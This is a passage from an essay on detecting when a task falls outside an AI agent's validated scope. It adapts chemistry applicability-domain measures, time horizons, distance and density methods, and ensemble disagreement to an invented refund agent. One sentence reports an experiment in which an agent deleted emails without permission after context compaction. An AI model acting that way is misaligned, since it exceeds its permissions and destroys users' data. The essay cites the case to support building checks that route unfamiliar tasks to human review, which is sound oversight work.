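Zhou and colleagues' ADeLe method (short for "annotated demand levels") provides the best evidence that descriptors can predict success on new tasks. It has 18 rubrics, each rating one kind of demand that a question makes on a scale from 0 to 5 or more. Eleven cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning or working out what other people believe, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual the question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it. A nineteenth score measures how hard the answer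 is to guess. With each step up a scale, roughly a tenth as many people could answer the question.

GPT-4o, a language model released by OpenAI in 2024, applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Its ratings had an average agreement index of 0.86 with those of five human raters, and researchers usually consider anything above 0.7 good. Zhou and colleagues then ran 15 language models on the questions.

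A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it answers half the questions correctly, provided the other demands are lower. One mid-sized reasoning model had abilities of 4.5 in quantitative, 4.3 in logical and 4.2 in inductive reasoning. It got 90.5% right on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that typically demand 2, 1 and 0 on those scales. It got 13.3% right on a set of olympiad problems with demands of around 4 and 5.

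To test prediction properly, they trained a simple classifier for each model that took the 19 numbers for a question and estimated the chance of a correct answer. They compared it with a classifier that used word vectors averaged over the question, and with a small language model fine-tuned on the question's text. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen question the model got right receives a higher estimate than a randomly chosen one it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The averages over the 15 models, weighted by accuracy, were:

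| Questions to predict | Ability ratings | Fine-tuned language model | Averaged word vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Tasks absent from the training data | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Benchmarks absent from the training data | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

The choice of descriptor hardly matters on familiar tasks, but it matters a lot on unfamiliar benchmarks, which is where a scope detector has to work. On those benchmarks, the word vectors did no better than guessing. I would not generalize that result to all embeddings, because these were GloVe vectors, a technique from 2014 that gives each word the same list of numbers in every context.

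The 0.75 may not hold for agents. The most accurate model in the study was OpenAI's o1, from 2024, and the tasks were written questions with checkable answers, almost none of which involved using tools. The ADeLe Team acknowledges that much more powerful models and agents have appeared since the first version. Reasoning models were also harder to predict. In the preprint of the same paper, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) report 0.71 for o1 on unfamiliar benchmarks, compared with 0.83 for GPT-4o. A predictor that scores 0.71 is good enough to choose which requests a person should look at first, but not to decide on its own which refunds go out.

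The 2026 paper suggests that prediction got worse on unfamiliar benchmarks partly because the training questions left gaps in the range of demands. If so, a more varied reference set would help more than a more sophisticated classifier. In the preprint, the six most informative dimensions predicted about as well as the full set, so a short list of well-chosen descriptors can be enough.

General ability ratings would probably be too coarse for the invented shop. Nearly every refund needs some reading and simple arithmetic, so a card refund and a split payment would get almost the same ratings. The ratings would be more useful to a company whose agent handles tasks as different as spreadsheets and legal questions.

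### Evidence from human working time

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes each task by a single number, the time a skilled person needs to complete it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time skilled people need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. It found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the current version, Time Horizon 1.1, uses the same method with more tasks. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) points out that a horizon is not the time an agent can work unattended.

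A common form of the calculation assumes that the log-odds of success fall by a fixed amount each time the human time doubles:

$$\ln \frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success, $t$ is the human time, $\alpha$ reflects the model's ability and $\beta$ sets how quickly $p$ falls as $t$ increases. An agent with a 50% horizon of one hour and a $\beta$ of 0.6 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 12 minutes and 95% of the time on tasks of about 2 minutes. A 50% horizon is therefore a poor guide to validated scope, which usually requires a much higher success rate.

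Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks, mostly in software. They checked their predictions on families of related tasks held out from the fitting. The time a human needs for a task predicted success well over the whole range, but between 2 and 30 minutes it made almost no difference. Moving a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than moving it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If the same held for refunds, which might take a clerk 5 or 10 minutes, human time would barely help the shop predict which ones the agent could handle.

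In their data, a model's repeated attempts at the same task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. The figure would have been about 60% if the time a task takes a human captured everything relevant and the attempts were otherwise independent. Tasks of equal length evidently differ in other ways that affect the model's success, which is one more reason for the shop to test new tasks instead of repeating old ones.

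The relationship between human time and AI success also does not carry over well from one kind of work to another. METR (2026) reports that horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, partly because models perceive screens poorly. Nguyen and Fithian cite weak links between human time and success for video understanding and for a broad range of economically relevant work. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) describes human time as a useful common measure for very different tasks, but notes exceptions, such as simple spatial puzzles, whose difficulty differs for humans and AI.

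The ADeLe Team argues that several dimensions together predict more than any single one. The team has an interest in this conclusion, but the 83% figure also supports it. Human completion time is still a reasonable descriptor for long software jobs, as long as the reference set also records each job's type of work.

### The refund agent's two descriptors

The invented shop picks two structured features that its code can store for each of the 500 tested tasks:

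| Descriptor | Mean | Standard deviation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tool calls | 8 | 3 | 2 to 18 |
| $\log_{10}$ of the amount in euros | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 to 3.2 |

The amount is the total value of the orders the request concerns, so it can be far larger than the refund, as when a customer returns a €120 item from a €1,500 order. The shop uses the order value because it is on record before the agent starts, whereas the agent has to work out the refund. On the logarithmic scale, the step from €10 to €100 is as large as the step from €100 to €1,000. The mean of 2.0 corresponds to €100, and the range runs from €10 to about €1,600.

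Nobody knows the number of tool calls in advance, but the shop can estimate it by asking the agent for a plan before it acts and counting the calls in the plan. The shop should first compare planned and actual counts on the reference tasks, in case the plans regularly list too few calls.

The shop can check whether the descriptors bear on success by looking at where its 40 failures were. Suppose 30 were in the half of the tasks with the most tool calls and 10 were in the other half. The number of calls would then be clearly informative. Suppose also that 24 were in the half with the larger amounts and 16 were in the other half. The shop would see about the same gap if the amount mattered only because bigger orders take more calls. Such a weak link would not be surprising, since METR notes that OpenAI found no correlation between a job's monetary value and a model's success on SWE-Lancer,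 a benchmark of paid software jobs. The shop keeps the amount anyway, because it shows how much a mistake could cost.

The two descriptors have a correlation of 0.6. If the relationship is roughly a straight line, a €10 order takes 4.4 calls on average and a €1,000 order takes 11.6. A €16 order that needs 14 calls is therefore very unusual, even though both values are within the tested ranges. A good distance formula has to account for the correlation.

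These descriptors easily distinguish "refund all orders like this" from "refund this order". At 8 calls and €100 per order, refunding 300 orders would take 2,400 calls and have a log amount of about 4.5, both far beyond anything in the tests. But if a customer split the payment for a €100 order equally between a card and a gift card, and the agent plans 8 calls, the request is exactly at the centre of the tested tasks. No distance computed from these two numbers could flag it, so the shop also has to record the payment method and check it separately.

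## Measuring how far a task lies from the validated tasks

Suppose the invented shop receives two more refund requests, one for an item from a €20 order and one for an item from a €500 order. The shop's records confirm that each request concerns a single item, paid for by card in euros, and the agent plans 14 tool calls for each. Every value is within the tested range, but 14 calls is unusual for a €20 order. Only some of the formulas that chemists use would flag that combination.

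### Boxes and hulls

A bounding box accepts a task if each descriptor lies between the lowest and highest tested values. With two descriptors, the box is a rectangle, and both requests fall inside it. The method assumes that the tests fill the rectangle evenly, but the shop's tests form a diagonal band because calls and amounts rise together. The €20 request falls in an empty corner. The box also depends entirely on the most extreme tests, so one odd test with 18 calls extends the accepted range of calls for orders of any value.

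A box is still useful because it takes one line of code per descriptor, staff can understand why it raised an alarm, and it catches a request such as "refund all orders like this", which would take 2,400 calls.

Rotating the axes deals with the empty corners. Principal component analysis replaces the original descriptors with new ones that are uncorrelated and follow the directions in which the data spread most. To compute them, the shop first standardises each descriptor by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. Fourteen calls is then $z_1 = (14-8)/3 = 2$. The amounts become $z_2 = -1.40$ for €20 and $+1.40$ for €500. The two components are

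$$u = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad v = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt 2}$$

A job with a high $u$ is both long and valuable, while one with a high $v$ has more calls than its value would suggest. With a correlation of 0.6, $v$ has a standard deviation of only 0.63, so the €20 request is 3.8 standard deviations from the mean on that axis and the €500 request is 0.7. If the descriptors are roughly normally distributed, the chance that any of the 500 tests has such a high $v$ is only about 4%. A box drawn along the new axes would therefore almost certainly exclude the €20 request. With more descriptors, the shop would also have to decide how many components to keep.

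The convex hull is the smallest region without dents that contains every test. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. It would probably exclude the €20 request too, but it becomes hard to compute as the number of descriptors grows. A more serious weakness of both kinds of box and the hull is that they accept everything between the outermost tests, even where there are no tests.

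### Distance from the average task

Instead of drawing a border, the shop can measure how far a request is from the average test. The standardised Euclidean distance is

$$d = \sqrt{z_1^2 + z_2^2}$$

This gives 2.44 for both requests. The formula treats every direction alike, so it ignores the correlation between calls and amounts.

The Mahalanobis distance takes the correlation into account. If $x$ holds a task's descriptors, $\mu$ their means and $\Sigma$ their covariance matrix, which records how much each descriptor varies and how they vary together, then

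$$D^2 = (x-\mu)^T \, \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)$$

For two standardised descriptors with correlation $r$, this becomes

$$D^2 = \frac{z_1^2 - 2 r z_1 z_2 + z_2^2}{1 - r^2}$$

With $r = 0.6$, the €20 request has a $D^2$ of 14.5 and the €500 request has 4.1. The values differ because larger orders take more calls on average. A €20 order takes about 5.5 calls and a €500 order about 10.5, both with a standard deviation of 2.4. Fourteen calls is therefore 3.5 standard deviations above the average for the small order and 1.5 above it for the large one.

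If the descriptors follow a normal distribution, $D^2$ follows a chi-square distribution. With two descriptors, the share of tasks at least as far out as a given one is $e^{-D^2/2}$. About 13% of tasks like the tested ones would be at least as far out as the €500 request, and about 0.07% at least as far out as the €20 request. Only 1% would have a $D^2$ above 9.21, so 9.21 is a common cut-off.

Chemists often report leverage, a quantity from regression that measures how strongly a data point can pull the fitted line. For $n$ reference tasks it is

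$$h = \frac{1}{n} + \frac{D^2}{n-1}$$

The usual warning line is $3p/n$, or three times the average leverage, where $p$ is the number of parameters in the regression. Two descriptors and a constant make three parameters, so the shop's line is $9/500 = 0.018$.

| Measure (invented requests) | 14 calls, €20 | 14 calls, €500 | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both descriptors within the tested range | Yes | Yes | – |
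| Standardised Euclidean distance | 2.44 | 2.44 | None agreed |
| Squared Mahalanobis distance | 14.5 | 4.1 | 9.21 |
| Leverage | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.018 |

Leverage adds nothing to the Mahalanobis distance here. The leverage cut-off of 0.018 corresponds to a $D^2$ of about 8, and the equivalent $D^2$ would stay close to 8 if the shop had 5,000 tests. This cut-off is slightly stricter, flagging about 1.8% of ordinary tasks instead of 1%. Sahigara, Mansouri and colleagues (2012) point out in *Comparison of Different Approaches to Define the Applicability Domain of QSAR Models* that leverage applies only to regression models. An agent isn't one, so the shop may as well use $D^2$ directly.

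### Holes in the middle of the tests

All distances from the average rely on the tests forming a single cluster around it. Suppose the shop had instead tested only quick refunds with 2 to 6 calls and complicated ones with 14 to 18, in equal numbers, so that the average was 10 calls. A new request that needs 10 calls is at distance zero from the average, has the lowest possible leverage, and lies inside both the box and the hull, even though every test was at least four calls away from it.

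The $k$-nearest-neighbours method finds the hole, because it measures the distance from the new task to the $k$ closest tests and averages those distances:

$$\bar d_k(x) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} d(x, x_i)$$

With 50 tests at each number of calls, the five nearest neighbours of a 4-call request would be at distance zero, and those of the 10-call request would be four calls away. The method depends on the chosen distance reflecting real similarity, and somebody has to choose $k$.

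A single cut-off for the whole space can be too strict where tests are sparse and too lenient where they are dense. Sahigara, Ballabio and colleagues (2013), in *Defining a novel k-nearest neighbours approach to assess the applicability domain*, therefore give each reference compound its own radius, in four steps:

1. Compute each reference compound's average distance from its $k$ nearest neighbours.
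2. From these averages, compute a reference value, $Q_3 + 1.5\,(Q_3 - Q_1)$, where $Q_1$ and $Q_3$ are the values below which a quarter and three quarters of them lie.
3. For each reference compound, keep the neighbours that are closer than this value. The compound's radius is its average distance from them. An isolated compound with no such neighbours gets the smallest radius in the set.
4. Accept a new compound if it lies within the radius of at least one reference compound, and count how many radii it falls within.

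The count is useful in itself, because a task covered by only one tested task deserves less trust than one covered by forty. Results depend little on $k$ unless it is very small. A reasonable default is the cube root of the number of reference cases, or about 8 for the shop's 500 tests.

Kernel density estimation also detects holes. It places a small hump, the kernel, on every test and adds the humps up, so the total is high where tests are plentiful and low where they are rare. Schultz, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models*, turn the density into a dissimilarity between 0 and 1:

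$$d(x) = 1 - \frac{\text{density at } x}{\text{highest density at any reference point}}$$

Their kernel falls to exactly zero at a distance called the bandwidth. With a bandwidth of up to four calls, no hump reaches the 10-call request, so its dissimilarity is 1. With a bandwidth of six calls, humps from both groups reach into the gap and its dissimilarity drops to 0.64. A wide bandwidth can therefore hide a gap between validated tasks. The 0-to-1 scale is also easy to misread, since the fairly ordinary €500 request has a dissimilarity of about 0.87 if the shop's two original descriptors are normally distributed.

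### Close to the tests, but close to failures

These distances don't account for whether the agent passed the tests. Suppose a customer returns part of a €100 bundle and the agent plans 8 calls. Both the amount and the number of calls match the average for the tested tasks. But the agent got only 11 of the 20 most similar bundle refunds right in the invented tests, so the request is outside the validated scope even though it is close to the tested tasks.

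A local success rate captures this. It is the share of the $k$ nearest tests that the agent passed:

$$s_k(x) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} y_i$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Here it is 55%. Nine failures in 20 rule out, with 95% confidence, a failure rate below about 26%, and the shop tolerates 10% at most. The shop's scope statement already excludes bundles by name, but the same calculation can find weak regions that nobody has thought to name.

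A task's neighbours must be tests of the same kind. If the shop ignored whether a refund involved a bundle, most of the 20 nearest tests would be single-item refunds, about 18 of the 20 would have passed, and the average would hide the weakness on bundles. The neighbours must also match the task's payment method. No split payments were tested, so they have no local success rate, and the shop should not use the rate for card refunds instead.

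With a small neighbourhood, it is also easier to show that the agent is unreliable in a region than to confirm that it is reliable. If the agent passed all 20 of the nearest tests, its failure rate could still be as high as 14%. To rule out 10%, it would have to pass 29 tests out of 29, and the extra nine would be less similar to the request. A larger $k$ alone won't solve this problem, but the shop can add tests in that region or accept a weaker claim.

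Sahigara and colleagues describe a stepwise approach, published in 2005, that counts a chemical as inside a model's domain only if it passes every check in a sequence of up to four. The chemical's physical and chemical properties must lie within the range of the training set. Its structure must resemble chemicals that the model predicted correctly, not just any chemicals in the set. The chemical must also fit the mechanism that the model assumes. If the body converts the chemical into other substances before it does harm, the simulation of that conversion must be reliable too.

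The first three checks carry over to refunds fairly directly. The shop can check the range of calls and amounts, then the similarity to tasks the agent passed, then whether the payment tool or the agent calculates the refund. Metabolism has a looser counterpart in jobs where the agent creates new subtasks, each of which may need its own check. Requiring a task to pass every check lowers the share of tasks accepted, but a good score on one measure then can't make up for a failure on another. That seems right for payments. If the agent has to divide a discount itself, the refund shouldn't be accepted just because its size is typical.

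### Did the excluded chemicals have worse predictions?

A distance measure is worth using only if it tends to exclude the cases that the model gets wrong. Sahigara and colleagues tested this on models of the bioconcentration factor, which measures how much a chemical builds up in an organism compared with the surrounding water. The models were small neural networks with five descriptors, trained on 378 compounds. The test set had 95 compounds from the same collection and 108 from another source that were less similar to the training compounds. For the distance and neighbour methods, the researchers set the cut-off so that 95% of the training compounds fell below it.

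The table covers one of their two models. The shares of squared error are calculated from the goodness-of-fit figures they published for the compounds each method kept. If the 10% of compounds that a method excluded accounted for 10% of the squared error, the method did no better than excluding compounds at random.

| Method | Excluded from the first test set | Their share of its squared error | Excluded from the second test set | Their share of its squared error |
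|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounding box | 0 of 95 | – | 2 of 108 (2%) | 18% |
| Principal-component box | 2 (2%) | 5% | 3 (3%) | 21% |
| Convex hull | 22 (23%) | 20% | 31 (29%) | 48% |
| Euclidean distance from the mean | 7 (7%) | 10% | 12 (11%) | 35% |
| Mahalanobis distance from the mean | 6 (6%) | 4% | 5 (5%) | 7% |
| Five nearest neighbours, Euclidean | 8 (8%) | 8% | 13 (12%) | 42% |
| Kernel density | 29 (31%) | 42% | 46 (43%) | 65% |

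On the second test set, the compounds that each method excluded had worse than average predictions. The nearest-neighbour rule made a good trade-off, removing 42% of the squared error by excluding 12% of the compounds. Kernel density removed more error but excluded almost half of the compounds, and few users would want a model that leaves so many without a prediction.

Most of the methods were close to useless on the first test set. Its compounds came from the same collection as the training set, and when nearly everything is familiar, the remaining differences in distance do little to predict error. The same would probably be true for a shop whose new requests closely match its tests.

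(The paper also prints the gap in typical error between excluded and retained compounds. For two of the nearest-neighbour rules, those entries are inconsistent with its own goodness-of-fit figures, and seem to be misprints. The table above does not use them.)

The Mahalanobis distance, which worked well on the two refund requests, was the weakest method on the second test set. With the other bioconcentration model, predictions were better for the compounds it excluded than for those it kept, in both test sets. This is probably because the Mahalanobis distance gives extra weight to differences in directions where the reference cases vary little, even if those directions are unrelated to errors. In the refund example, it helps only if unusually long jobs on small orders are harder for the agent. Measuring distance to neighbours instead of the mean largely removed the problem on the second test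 set, even with the Mahalanobis formula.

Later results on the first test set show that distance measures can miss most of a model's worst predictions. Sahigara and colleagues (2013) compared their local-radius method with a dozen others on the same 95 compounds. Their method excluded four. Predictions tended to be better for compounds that fell within many radii, although some that fell within few were predicted very well. Six compounds had errors of more than twice the model's standard error, but the method excluded only one of them because the other five were similar enough to the training compounds. The ordinary nearest-neighbour rule also caught one of the six. The strictest density method caught four, but it rejected 29 of the 95 compounds.

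The choice of cut-off matters as much as the choice of distance, and chemists have often picked it by convention. A common rule adds half a standard deviation to the average distance among reference cases. In the 2012 comparison, rules of this type excluded 15 to 38 compounds per test set from the model above when using Euclidean or city-block distance from the mean. On the first test set, predictions were slightly better for the excluded compounds than for the rest. *SIGMAP* (Lomuscio, Corriero and colleagues, 2024), which predicts whether molecules bind to the sigma-1 receptor, a protein of interest for treating brain diseases, uses a similar rule. Its limit is an average distance plus a margin based on the same default of 0.5. The result was 7.52, which for fingerprints of ones and zeros means a difference in about 57 positions out of 1,024. This limit isn't tied to the point where errors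 become unacceptable. Conformal prediction offers a better-founded way to choose the threshold.

### Density and error in materials science

Schultz and colleagues tested kernel density more broadly. They trained four types of model on each of five data sets. Four of the data sets contained measured or simulated material properties, such as the strength of steels and the temperatures at which materials become superconducting, and the fifth was artificial. To obtain test cases unlike the training data, they grouped similar cases into clusters and withheld whole clusters. They counted a prediction as in-domain if its error was smaller than the error from always guessing the average.

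Errors generally rose with dissimilarity. When the researchers sorted cases into ten bins by dissimilarity, a single cut-off perfectly separated the good bins from the bad ones in 16 of 20 combinations of model and data. But they chose each cut-off using the same bins they scored it on, which they acknowledge can lead to overfitting.

The results were weaker for individual predictions, which are what a refund agent's detector has to judge. The researchers chose the cut-off that maximised F1, a score that combines precision (the share of accepted cases that were truly in-domain) with recall (the share of in-domain cases that the method accepted). F1 was above 0.7 in 18 of the 20 combinations. But in seven of the 20, recall was 100% and precision was no higher than the share of in-domain cases in the data, so a detector that accepted every case would have scored the same. For example, one superconductor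 model had an F1 of 0.77, although the cut-off filtered out no bad predictions. Dissimilarity still carried some information about error in those seven combinations, and a stricter cut-off would have used it, but accepting every case gave the highest F1.

A stricter cut-off can reject many materials that should be accepted. In one data set on how atoms diffuse through metals, the dissimilarity cut-off had to be as low as 0.45 for 95% of accepted materials to belong to chemically related groups. At that level, the method accepted only 20% of the related materials.

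The number of descriptors also had a modest effect. F1 was about 0.09 higher with 25 or 50 descriptors than with larger sets of up to 1,000, which is another reason for the shop to keep its list short. The withheld cases also need to differ enough from the training cases. When Schultz and colleagues repeated the exercise on artificial data without distinct clusters, the two groups were too similar for the method to learn where errors begin. A shop that tests only ordinary refunds would have the same problem.

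All of this concerns tables of well-defined features. Schultz and colleagues did not test text or images, but they suggest that a neural network's internal representations might serve as features for such data.

### Distances inside neural networks

Machine-learning researchers had already tried that for image classifiers. They usually use the layer just before the output, which represents an image as perhaps a thousand numbers. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) traces the best-known method to a 2018 proposal by Lee and colleagues. The method computes the average features of each class of training image and one covariance matrix for all classes, then scores a new image by its Mahalanobis distance from the nearest class average. A 2021 variant subtracts from this score the image's distance from the overall average, to make images that differ only slightly from the training classes easier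 to detect. Deep nearest-neighbour methods, in use since about 2022, find the training images with the most similar features in the same layer.

The Mahalanobis version assumes that the feature vectors in each class follow a normal distribution, and that this distribution has the same shape for every class. Müller and Hein show that many networks violate both assumptions. The length of the feature vector affects the score and varies much more than it would under a normal distribution. Images with short feature vectors get low distances even when they are nothing like the training data, so plain black or single-colour images often pass when they should be easy to reject.

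At a false alarm rate of 5%, the method missed 58% of out-of-distribution images on one strong network and 31% on another, although the first network was the more accurate classifier. Dividing each feature vector by its length before computing distances improved detection consistently across 44 networks. With this change, the best network missed 18%.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that such repairs cannot fix the basic problem, which is that a classifier learns only the features that separate its own classes. They trained one on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing, because the training had not required the network to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat. Detecting the split payment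 poses the same problem when the shop records only calls and amounts.

A distance can also use too many features. When Li and colleagues kept only those most useful for detecting a particular kind of outlier, the AUROC rose by more than ten percentage points on average. But the best features for one kind made detection of other kinds worse, and nobody can select them without examples of future outliers. This supports having the shop add a descriptor whenever a real incident shows that one was missing, without expecting a general-purpose distance to detect the next incident.

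Generative models learn how probable each input is, but flagging the inputs to which they assign low probability can be unreliable. Li and colleagues point to a series of studies in which such models assigned higher probability to outliers than to familiar data. Even perfect probabilities would have limits for agents, because a probable sentence can describe an untested job. For example, "Please refund my order" is a very common customer message, even when the order is of a kind the agent was never tested on.

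Large language models also present practical obstacles. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (2026) notes that estimating the necessary statistics from a language model's training data is impractical, and instead measures uncertainty by how close the model is to choosing a different next word. According to *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (2025), outsiders cannot access the hidden layers of many models, and using those layers takes substantial resources even with access. The shop avoids the first obstacle because it needs statistics only for its own 500 tests, but the second remains if it rents its model.

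### Do large models make distance irrelevant?

A sceptic could object that these methods come from small models fitted to a few hundred chemicals. A large language model is trained on a very wide range of text and often succeeds at tasks that nobody tested, so a task's distance from 500 refund tests may have little to do with whether the agent fails.

Much of this is correct. The neural networks in the bioconcentration study were trained on only 378 compounds, so distance from those compounds was distance from all their training data. But the refund agent's tests cover only a tiny part of what its model has learned. Schultz and colleagues mention earlier materials research in which many predictions that looked like extrapolation were in regions with plenty of training data. Similarly, an agent that succeeds far from the shop's tests may be doing tasks close to its model's training data, but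 the shop can't check. Distance from the tests measures how little evidence the shop has, and only indirectly how likely the agent is to fail.

Distance also ignores direction, so a refund with 2 calls is exactly as far from the average as one with 14. The agent failed less often on tests with fewer calls, so the shorter refund is probably safer. Similarly, the reasoning model in Zhou and colleagues' study did far better on school mathematics, which was well below its abilities, than on olympiad problems. A detector could therefore be more lenient towards tasks that are far from the tests because they are easier.

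But people can misjudge which direction is easier. Acrolein, for example, is unexpectedly toxic for the smallest member of its family. A refund in yen needs less decimal arithmetic than one in euros, yet the invented agent fails on yen. Leniency in a direction should depend on test results along it, not on a clerk's sense of what is simple.

Distance can still matter when the model is capable. In the inbox experiment by Wang and colleagues, the agent deleted emails without permission only after the session had grown long enough for compaction. The task's size alone had taken it outside the conditions in which the agent had behaved well, so a count of emails or tokens would have given warning. By contrast, the averaged word vectors in Zhou and colleagues' study predicted success on unfamiliar benchmarks no better than chance. The evidence from language models therefore supports measuring distance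 along specific, relevant descriptors much more strongly than measuring how unusual a request sounds in general.

The shop can check with little work whether distance predicts failure for its own agent. For each of the 500 tested tasks, it computes the distance to the nearest other tests, then compares the failure rates of the most and least isolated tasks. Suppose the 100 most isolated tasks contained 14 failures and the 100 least isolated contained 4. Chance would rarely produce such a gap, so distance helps predict this agent's failures. If both groups had contained 8, the shop could reasonably stop treating isolation within the tested range as a warning sign, which would save its staff some unnecessary reviews. It still could not apply that finding to a request that needs 2,400 calls, because even its most isolated test is far smaller.

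## Using disagreement and stated confidence as warning signs

Suppose a customer of the invented shop returns a kettle bought by card for €60. Hundreds of tests resemble this request, and the agent passed nearly all of them. Before the agent acts, the shop asks it for a plan ten times. Six of the plans are to refund the full €60, three are to deduct the return postage, and one is to refuse the refund because the kettle came back too late. No measure of distance from the tests would flag this request, because the refund is so ordinary. The disagreement between the plans is a separate warning sign that needs its own handling.

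### Three questions behind one term

Hanser, Barber and colleagues (2016) argue in *Applicability domain* that chemists use that term for several ideas at once, which confuses the people who rely on their models. Hanser (2018) divides it into three questions, asked in order, in slides also titled *Applicability Domain*. For each question, the right-hand column of the table gives an invented refund that fails it.

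| Question | What a chemist checks | Refund that fails here |
|---|---|---|
| Applicability: can the model be used on this case at all? | The class of compound, the range of its descriptors, and any chemical group absent from the training set | A split payment, which no test covered |
| Reliability: is the prediction good enough for this use? | How close the nearest known compounds are, how good their measurements are, and how well the model predicted them | Part of a discounted bundle, where the agent passed 18 of 40 tests |
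| Decidability: does the evidence clearly favour one answer? | Whether similar compounds, or the parts of the model, agree | The kettle |

The model's developers set the limits on where it can be applied, while the user decides how much reliability and clarity the job needs. Checking that a task falls within those limits comes before looking at whether the agent's answers agree. For example, if a shop has no tests showing how often agreeing plans are right for split-payment orders, it learns little when ten plans for such an order agree.

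People still confuse whether a model is unsure with whether an input falls outside its domain. Daood, Carey and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Modeling for ABC Transporter Efflux and Inhibition*, predicted which chemicals bind to or block four proteins that pump drugs out of cells. Their models return a probability for each compound. The researchers labeled compounds with values between 0.4 and 0.6 "out-of-domain" and left them out when measuring performance.

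In Hanser's terms, a probability of 0.5 is a failure of decidability. A compound can get 0.5 even when the training set is full of its close relatives, if some are active and others are not. A compound unlike anything in the training set can get 0.95, and this rule would accept it. Leaving out near-ties may well make the remaining predictions more accurate. But anyone who reads that a compound is "in-domain" will assume that somebody compared its structure with the training set, which this rule does not do.

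"Equivocal zone" is a better name for the band of predicted probabilities around 0.5. *When Should You Trust Your Predictions?*, a textbook chapter, takes the term from medical testing and applies it to 50 simulated cases. Discarding the nine cases with probabilities within 0.15 of 0.5 raised accuracy only from 78% to 80%, and six of the nine discarded predictions were correct.

### How an ensemble turns disagreement into an expected error

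An ensemble is a group of models trained for the same job. Chemists use one to estimate the error of a single prediction as follows:

1. Draw many random samples from the training data, with replacement, and train one model on each.
2. Let every model predict the new compound.
3. Take the average as the prediction and the standard deviation as the measure of disagreement.
4. Repeat this for compounds with known values, using only models that did not train on them. Sort these compounds by disagreement and calculate the typical error in each group.
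5. Find the group that matches the new compound's disagreement, and read off the expected error.

With $M$ models, whose predictions are $\hat y_1$ to $\hat y_M$ and average $\bar y$, the standard deviation is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(\hat y_m - \bar y)^2}$$

The last two steps are needed because $\sigma$ is not itself the error. *Applicability domain of QSAR models* (Sushko, 2011) gives an example from an ensemble that predicts $\log K_{OW}$ for platinum compounds. Where the spread ($\sigma$) was below 0.13, the typical error was 0.21, or a factor of 1.6 in $K_{OW}$. Where the spread was about 0.30, the error was 0.74, and where it was above 0.51, the error was 0.85, or a factor of seven. The error increased with the spread, but not in proportion to it, and was often larger than the spread.

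For yes-or-no predictions, a chemist can combine the disagreement with how close the average is to the cut-off $c$:

$$q = \Phi\left(-\frac{|\bar y - c|}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and $q$ is the share of a bell curve centred on the average that falls on the wrong side of the cut-off. If the average is 0.7 and the cut-off is 0.5, $q$ is 2% when the spread is 0.1 and 31% when it is 0.4.

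### Disagreement against distance

The Ames test checks whether a chemical causes mutations in bacteria. In 2009, twelve teams used results for 4,361 compounds to build 29 models that predict the test's outcome, then applied the models to another 2,181 compounds whose results they hadn't seen. According to Sushko's slides (2012), each model was right for 74% to 82% of the compounds, and the averaged prediction of all 29 was right for 83%. Laboratories that run the test on the same compound agree about 90% of the time.

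Sushko therefore used each warning measure to pick out the largest group of compounds on which a model was at least 90% accurate. The three best of the 14 measures all used disagreement among the 29 models. The best known of these three, the $q$ above, picked out 35% to 70% of the compounds, depending on the model. Leverage came last and could not pick out such a group for any model.

The table shows how well $q$ sorted the test compounds for one of the models, which was right on 81% of them overall:

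| Test compounds, from least to most doubtful | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| First 500 | 95% |
| Next 500 | 90% |
| Next 500 | 83% |
| Next 500 | 68% |
| Last 181 | 54% |

The model was right on only 55% of the 135 most doubtful compounds, those with the highest $q$, which is little better than a coin toss. Its developers had also supplied a novelty check, which flagged 135 compounds in thinly populated parts of the descriptor space. The model was right on 79% of those, so the check barely separated good predictions from bad ones.

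The comparison is a little unfair to distance measures because the average of all 29 models was also the most accurate predictor, so measures based on it used better information than measures based on one team's descriptors. When Sushko set those measures aside, the best remaining ones still came from the models' outputs: the spread within a single team's ensemble, and how far a prediction was from the cut-off.

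Some of the disagreement also came from the laboratory. Among compounds tested in several experiments, the results agreed 97% of the time for the 150 most confident predictions and 91% for the 150 least confident. A high $q$ can therefore mean that the right answer is in dispute. The same may be true of the kettle. If the shop's policy doesn't make clear who pays for return postage, two clerks might also disagree, and more tests of the agent would not settle the question.

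Later comparisons on more data sets agree with the Ames result. Klingspohn, Mathea and colleagues (2017), in *Efficiency of different measures for defining the applicability domain of classification models*, tested six kinds of classifier on ten data sets. For every classifier, every measure of confidence had a better average rank than every measure of novelty. They explain that an unusual compound may still be easy to classify, because it can be far from all the training compounds and also far from the boundary between the two classes, on the correct side.

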